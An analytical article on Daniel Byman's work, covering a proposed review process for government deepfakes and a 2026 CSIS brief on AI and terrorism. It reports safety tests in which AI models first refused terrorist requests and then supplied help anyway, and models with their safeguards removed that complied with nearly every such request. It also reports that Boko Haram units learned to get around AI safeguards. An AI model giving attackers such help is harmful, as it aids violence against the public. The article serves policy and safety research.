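The strongest point in the deepfake's favor is its small audience. Only Putin and a few officials need to see the video, and Putin would have his own reasons to keep it quiet, as Byman pointed out in *How Should Governments Use Deepfakes?* (2024), a Lawfare podcast with Eugenia Lostri. Its serious goal also helps, since the experts were most willing to accept a deepfake used against an immediate threat. The general is less prominent than a head of state, but he is a real, living person who could deny everything.

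It is much less certain that the plan would work. The agency would need precise intelligence to plant the video where Putin would find and believe it. Even then, the authors expected a fake involving one general to have a limited strategic effect. Publishing true evidence of the invasion plans might have a greater effect.

The deepfake could lead Putin to speed up the invasion or purge his officers, and the general could lose his freedom or his life for something he never said. Even a handful of viewers can make decisions that affect millions of people.

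The law on such a video is unsettled. In wartime, planting false intelligence for an enemy to intercept is a lawful ruse. The United States would not be at war with Russia, so the main question is whether the video amounts to coercive interference in another country's affairs. One definition that Byman and his co-authors quote covers any act intended to stop a state from doing something it would otherwise do. The video might fit that definition, though Russia has no legal right to invade its neighbor. Experts disagree about whether a country can take countermeasures on behalf of another that has been wronged.

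The biggest problem may be that a deepfake could be traced to its maker. Byman imagined an official leaking how the agency fooled Putin, to win credit or a larger budget. Russia could then dismiss genuine evidence of its conduct as another American fake.

On balance the case looks weak, because the benefit is speculative and the harms are easy to foresee. But someone who thought the video had a good chance of preventing a war could use the same seven factors to approve it. The authors did not weight the factors or set thresholds. They presented the list as a first attempt and expected experience to improve it.

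### Who would decide

The CSIS report proposes a "deepfake equities commission," a White House working group under a senior director of the National Security Council. It would have members from the Departments of Defense, Justice, State and Treasury and from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. An agency that wanted to use a deepfake would present its case, including the likely damage if the public found out. At first the president would have to approve every use, but could delegate that power during an ongoing conflict to the secretary of defense or another high-ranking official.

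The authors also suggested including someone from civil society with a security clearance. Suppose an agency wants to discredit a dictator with a deepfake that shows his forces persecuting a minority. A voting-rights group might point out that members of that minority in the United States would fear for their relatives and lobby Congress on the basis of a lie. A health organization might worry that if the fake were exposed, people would trust the government less about vaccines.

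Byman told Lostri that deciding who should represent the American people was one of the hardest problems for him. The intelligence agencies know the adversary and the Justice Department knows the law, but nobody in government is responsible for the integrity of public information. One outsider seems a modest answer, because that person would be alone among security officials and would have to keep the discussions secret.

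### Two views of detection

Byman and his colleagues' argument against deepfakes depends partly on whether people will discover them, and their views on this changed. In January 2023, they feared that detection might eventually become infeasible, because anyone who makes deepfakes can use a new detector as the system's discriminator and train the generator to beat it. They therefore preferred to authenticate genuine material, for example with separate codes that confirm an order.

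By May 2024, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian were writing that deepfake detection was at an early stage but improving "by leaps and bounds." They expected the public to eventually learn about most government deepfakes through better detection, leaks or journalism.

The later view was optimistic for its time. Two months earlier, Subrahmanian had told Lostri that existing detectors did not do very well in his lab's experiments. *Combating Deepfakes* (2024), a summary from the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also found that detectors were of limited use in real-world conditions.

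The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a fake that fools today's detectors may still be caught two years later as detectors improve. Byman made this point on the podcast and credited it to Subrahmanian, saying he had not thought of it before. Better detectors would not help if the best fakes eventually left no traces, but leaks would still be a risk, so the case for restraint does not depend entirely on detection.

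### Would the review work?

Secrecy is a difficulty. Byman and colleagues themselves called the software review "a murky process," known mostly from one document the government released in 2017. The Northwestern Security and AI Lab had recommended that governments publish the rules for deepfakes and let the relevant agencies audit their use, while keeping the fakes and their targets secret. Citizens could then judge the rules but not how officials applied them.

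Speed matters too, since an agency might have only a day or two to respond to a crisis. Drawing on his knowledge of counterterrorism, Byman told Lostri that the American government's reviews of targeted killings of terrorist leaders were slow at first but became fairly efficient as officials learned the rules and compared new cases with old ones. The comparison is a little worrying because a procedure that makes approvals routine could also make deepfakes common, which he wants to prevent.

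In March 2023 The Intercept reported that U.S. Special Operations Command was already seeking deepfake technology to influence foreign audiences. John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer, responded in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He agreed with the Brookings paper that decisions about using deepfakes need careful deliberation, but he drew a firmer line between war and peace. He wanted the military to develop deepfakes for deceiving enemies in armed conflict, but thought that in peacetime the damage to American credibility would outweigh any benefit. Under this rule, the United States could not use the video of the disloyal general unless it was already at war with Russia. The rule is easier to apply than the seven factors, but it would forbid a peacetime deepfake even to prevent a genocide.

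The review also probably would not bind anyone. Byman and his co-authors proposed a White House working group rather than a law, so a president could presumably ignore or abolish it. Officials may also disagree about which operations it covers. The former White House lawyer told Byman and his co-authors that once a president had approved a covert action, the CIA alone would decide whether to use deepfakes in it. Tramazzo thought that military deepfakes supporting a campaign were probably exempt from the covert action law. Byman and his co-authors were also inconsistent about who would make the final decision. Their March 2024 report requires the president's approval, but in their article two months later, the working group decides.

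The process was still a proposal in May 2024. It is unclear whether any government had adopted a similar one by late 2026, and a government could run such a review without announcing it.

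## What does he say AI will do to terrorism?

Byman's papers on deepfakes were mostly about how governments might use them. In 2026 he and Subrahmanian turned to terrorists in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief CSIS published on July 10. They forecast that AI will strengthen existing trends, such as online propaganda and attacks by lone actors, rather than create new kinds of terrorism. They also argue that AI will help governments catch terrorists, at considerable risk to privacy and civil liberties.

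### Why terrorists are cautious

Byman and Subrahmanian start from how terrorist groups have treated earlier technologies. Most groups are conservative about adopting them because failure is so damaging. A new type of bomb that doesn't explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing it gives the security services more chances to notice. Few members are scientists or engineers, and simple weapons work well enough. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

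Terrorists adopt technology that others have already proven. The September 11 hijackers combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack. The Islamic State used ordinary social media better than most governments. In 2023 Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group based in Pakistan, used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect terrorists to rely on commercial and free AI models as these become part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary."

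Past false alarms are a reason to take this view seriously. In 2009 President Obama warned that al-Qaeda and other groups wanted to launch a cyberattack on the United States. Researchers have not yet confidently attributed any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization. Since then, terrorists have killed many people with knives and vehicles.

Some groups are less cautious than others, though. Sara Harmouch, a counterterrorism researcher at George Washington University, called the brief's argument convincing in Asia Times but thought it left open how groups differ. Islamic State networks tend to adopt AI first and correct themselves later. In June 2025 Islamic State Khorasan, the group's Afghan branch, declared in its English-language magazine that learning about AI was a religious duty for every Muslim. The publisher later withdrew this claim, reportedly after other jihadists ridiculed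 it. Al-Qaeda's supporters use AI too, but in 2025 one of their outlets also translated Western essays on whether AI changes the nature of war.

### Propaganda, fraud and chatbots

Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to matter most in activities such as propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and keeping an organization running. Propaganda once required printing presses, translators and a media staff. AI can now do much of that work cheaply and adapt a message to different audiences, appealing to religious identity in one version and anger at immigrants in another.

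Synthetic presenters also protect propagandists, because no real narrator risks being identified and caught. Islamic State Khorasan has reportedly held AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023. Videos with synthetic newsreaders appeared after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, which killed more than 130 people, and after an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, that May. The brief attributes the Moscow bulletins to the Khorasan branch, but Harmouch writes that supporters circulated one. Supporters can experiment without putting an organization at risk, so their videos are weak evidence of how readily the groups themselves adopt AI.

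More propaganda does not necessarily produce more recruits. Most of it fails, and the large platforms have far more AI expertise than the groups they are trying to remove. Byman and Subrahmanian worry more about the hours after an attack, when facts are scarce and rumors spread quickly. Even without AI, amateur investigators online wrongly named a Brown University student as a suspect after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and people tried to organize a manhunt. Convincing fake images could make such episodes worse and push a government or community into overreacting, which is often what terrorists want.

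AI can also help terrorists raise money through phishing messages, forged documents and fake charities. Byman and Subrahmanian expect the gains to be uneven because terrorists are usually less skilled at fraud than professional criminals.

Byman and Subrahmanian think the most socially significant effect may come from chatbots. People have usually entered extremist movements through friends, relatives or a charismatic recruiter. A chatbot could play some of these roles for an isolated person, answering questions and validating grievances for months. The brief gives no example of a chatbot that turned someone into a terrorist. In a weaker British case, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, and he had discussed his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot "girlfriend." Byman and Subrahmanian caution that most isolated people never become terrorists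 and that AI may only reinforce grievances people already have.

Even so, small effects on individuals could matter a good deal in the United States. In *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026*, another CSIS report, Byman and Margolis write that the threat there comes mainly from lone actors and loose networks, often with niche or blended ideologies.

### How much AI adds to an attack

Terrorists can also use AI to research targets, plan travel, translate documents and get technical advice. Much of this information is already online, but AI organizes it faster and answers follow-up questions. In May 2026, Indian investigators alleged that the main suspect in a November 2025 Delhi bombing that killed 11 people had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosives. The allegation doesn't show how much ChatGPT added.

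Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make low-level attackers somewhat more competent, but they don't expect a large increase in sophisticated attacks. Untrained people panic and make mistakes, and a complex operation takes trust, money and experience that software can't supply. This fits Byman's long-held view that people overrate terrorists' skill.

They do not expect the safeguards at large AI companies to solve the problem. Many independent developers have little incentive to add safeguards. On May 26, 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, hosted 368,944 text generation models that anyone could download. That number is a crude measure because many of the models are variants of the same few systems, but a terrorist needs only one capable model without working safeguards.

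Nine days before the brief appeared, the London nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism published *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a test of safeguards that put almost 2,500 questions to 27 leading models. About a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models fully refused 57 percent of the time, and in another 15 percent of responses they first refused and then supplied the material anyway. Two open models with their safeguards removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Openness alone did not determine the results, since the open model Falcon3 ranked among the safest, alongside Anthropic's Claude.

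The test used single questions in English and covered 26 of 151 kinds of misuse, so the organization regards its results as a minimum. In October, CBS News's *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed the organization's safety test.

These results complicate the brief's argument from history. If terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple, reliable and easy to get, an open model without safeguards should suit them very well. It can also run on private hardware, where no company can see what its users ask. The results do not refute the brief, though, because getting a useful answer is still far from carrying out a successful attack.

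Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, sees more danger in ordinary weapons. In *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, he agrees that AI is most likely to help with conventional attacks but thinks the toll could be devastating. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, compared with 5 in the Boston Marathon bombing and its aftermath, and the 2015 Paris attacks killed 130, compared with 14 in the San Bernardino shooting. Brobst attributes these differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can assist with.

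His comparison probably overstates the importance of information. The Oklahoma City bombers drew on military training, and some of the Paris attackers had been to Syria. However, he identifies a weakness in how the brief uses its 80 percent figure. The figure shows which weapons terrorists choose, but AI could make attacks with those weapons deadlier.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI helped with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. These cases do not settle the matter, because the category is broader than Byman's definition of terrorism and some of the attackers might have killed as many people without AI. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* describes a later case, in which police arrested a Montreal teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly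 with some help from AI.

Governments could also give AI tools to the groups they sponsor. Byman and Subrahmanian are particularly concerned about Iran, which has capable hackers and many allied militias. As in *Deadly Connections*, Byman expects sponsors to limit what they share, because they fear retaliation and may not want their clients to gain abilities they can't control. He and Subrahmanian expect sponsors to help mainly with propaganda, influence campaigns and cyber disruption.

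### Does the forecast hold when AI improves this fast?

Some of the brief's reasons for caution do not depend on how good AI is, since a group still has to find people it can trust, move weapons and avoid informers. Other reasons weaken as AI improves. Terrorists avoided complicated methods partly because they lacked engineers and experiments were dangerous, and better AI reduces both problems.

The best field evidence comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026). They told her that the group had begun using AI years earlier. Byman discussed her findings with her and Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University, in *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence*,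 a Lawfare podcast released on September 1, 2026.

Juelich's interviewees described AI as a round-the-clock assistant. Boko Haram's commanders used it to identify and maintain captured weapons, plan attacks and work out afterward what had gone wrong. Before they had AI, they often had to wait for advice from Islamic State contacts. Only mid-ranking commanders and above had access, because leaders did not trust their foot soldiers. Special units learned to get around safeguards and trained other members, with help from Islamic State operatives.

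One commander told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Byman and Subrahmanian expected the danger of failure to discourage experiments, but this commander saw it as a reason to use AI.

The accounts come from former members, and it is hard to measure how much AI helped. The group struggled with false answers from AI and a shortage of technical skill. Some members died experimenting with explosives after following AI instructions, possibly incorrectly. Attacks by Islamic State West Africa Province, an offshoot of Boko Haram, rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. But Juelich warned that many other things could make a group more powerful.

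Her work also shows that evidence of how terrorists use AI arrives late. In December 2025, Marcus Fowler, a former CIA agent who heads a cybersecurity company, called militants' more sophisticated uses of AI "aspirational" (Fortune, 2025). By then, if Juelich's interviewees are right, Boko Haram had already been using AI in its operations. Her own evidence goes no further than mid-2025. A forecast based on observed behavior therefore relies on what terrorists did a year or more ago, with weaker models than they can use today.

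On the podcast, Byman asked whether AI was making terrorists perhaps 20 percent better at what they already do or would change terrorism as dynamite did. Bacon thought the change was mostly incremental, making some groups 5 or 10 percent better at some activities. She was less sure about future organizations built around AI from the start.

Juelich thought that small gains could add up until a group did something it had long failed to do. Her interviewees said this had happened with armed drones. The West African group had already searched the internet and received foreign help, but AI gave it the specific answers it still needed. Armed drones were new to that group, though not to war, and Juelich worried that analysts defined "new capability" too narrowly.

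Byman did not give his own verdict on what AI will do to terrorism. He said that many experts on terrorism and technology had built their reputations studying social media, which won't help anyone make a better bomb. He added that older analysts, including himself, can find it harder to grasp everything a new technology changes.

By December his emphasis had shifted somewhat. In an editor's note to Juelich's article, he wrote that terrorist groups were "eagerly turning to artificial intelligence for far more than propaganda." This is not a reversal, since the brief had also predicted that AI would help with attacks, and he may have been summarizing her argument. But "eagerly" is hard to reconcile with the theory that terrorist groups are cautious adopters.

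The forecast seems sound for the near term, since there is no evidence yet that AI has produced a new kind of terrorism. It is much less reliable over several years, because AI is getting better at the skills terrorists lack. Byman and Subrahmanian call for regular reappraisals but do not say what evidence would change their minds. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* is easier to check because it ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

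### Biological and chemical weapons

Byman and Subrahmanian think an AI-assisted biological attack is unlikely but could be catastrophic. They acknowledge that advanced models now outperform experts at some narrow scientific tasks. But an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and practical experience, and methods that work in a simulation may fail outside it. They expect AI to help with specific difficulties rather than remove all of them at once.

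Their other reason for doubt is that most terrorist groups want political change and have supporters they would rather not kill. The greater danger comes from people without such supporters, including apocalyptic cults and those the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists," who hate society and want it to collapse. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientists and engineers among its members and also sought biological weapons.

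Juelich was less reassured about motive. She pointed out that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had both tried to build chemical and biological weapons. Her interviewees said Boko Haram's leaders had apparently discussed biological weapons, though these seemed out of reach, and had disagreed about whether to release one but not about whether to acquire it. A group might want such a weapon for leverage. She considered chemical weapons the more realistic danger for now.

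Bacon did not expect a group like al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, to seek these weapons. She worried about the rare group that already has scientific skill and wants mass casualties, and asked what Aum Shinrikyo might have done with today's AI. Her view is close to the brief's. Byman told them that anyone who dismisses the threat needs to be very confident, because the consequences of being wrong are so large.

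### AI in the hands of governments

The other half of the brief is about counterterrorism. Terrorists and governments have always adapted to each other. When the Provisional IRA planted bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, the British developed ways to inspect and disarm them remotely. AI can now look for suspicious purchases and travel, connect scattered records, and find posts that recruit for terrorist groups. It can transcribe and translate phone calls and give each call a threat score, or follow vehicles in drone and satellite footage.

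Such systems will also flag many innocent people, even if they are accurate, because terrorists are so rare. Suppose a country of 10 million people contains 100 future attackers, and a system classifies 99 percent of both attackers and innocent people correctly. It would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a future attacker.

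Byman and Subrahmanian also fear that officials will trust the software even when its evidence is weak. They think governments' misuse of AI in the name of counterterrorism may be one of the greatest long-term dangers, because a system built to find terrorists could expand into political monitoring and social control.

Bacon had recently seen both the benefits and the danger in Somalia. The government has installed cameras across Mogadishu that track vehicles, license plates and drivers, which has made it much harder for al-Shabaab to use car bombs. It was also about to introduce an AI system that monitors social media in Somali, a language that most companies' content moderation doesn't cover. But the government can also use these tools to follow its political opponents, and Bacon said they were already starting to be used for broader repression.

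The brief makes five recommendations:

- Governments should require independent experts to audit AI systems for counterterrorism, including companies' claims about them.
- AI companies and governments should set up permanent ways to share information, assess threats and coordinate in a crisis.
- Governments should support rigorous testing for chemical and biological risks, and companies should have some obligation to build safeguards, which an independent body would test.
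- Surveillance and prediction systems should have transparent oversight, judicial review and accountability.
- Analysts should not treat technology as the cause of extremist violence, which also depends on grievances, conflict, identity and politics.

Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI mainly to make ordinary attackers a little more competent, but the only safeguards they ask companies to build are against chemical and biological weapons. They also have no specific proposal for open models, despite the Hugging Face figures. Juelich suggests minimum safety standards for all providers, which would help with ordinary attackers because a user refused by one company can otherwise try another. She concedes that strong safeguards do little good while highly capable open models are freely available.

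Brobst wants AI companies to treat conventional weapons almost as seriously as weapons of mass destruction. He also wants them to help police and intelligence agencies identify suspicious accounts, even when users have not clearly broken the rules. This might stop some attacks, but it would create the kind of surveillance that Byman and Subrahmanian want courts to control.

### AI as a motive for terrorism

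The brief treats AI as a tool for terrorists and governments, but fear or hatred of AI could also become a reason for violence. Byman's program at CSIS addressed that possibility in October. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examines anti-AI violence so far and how new terrorist causes emerge.

Byman does not appear to have written about loss of control, the risk that AI systems could escape human control.
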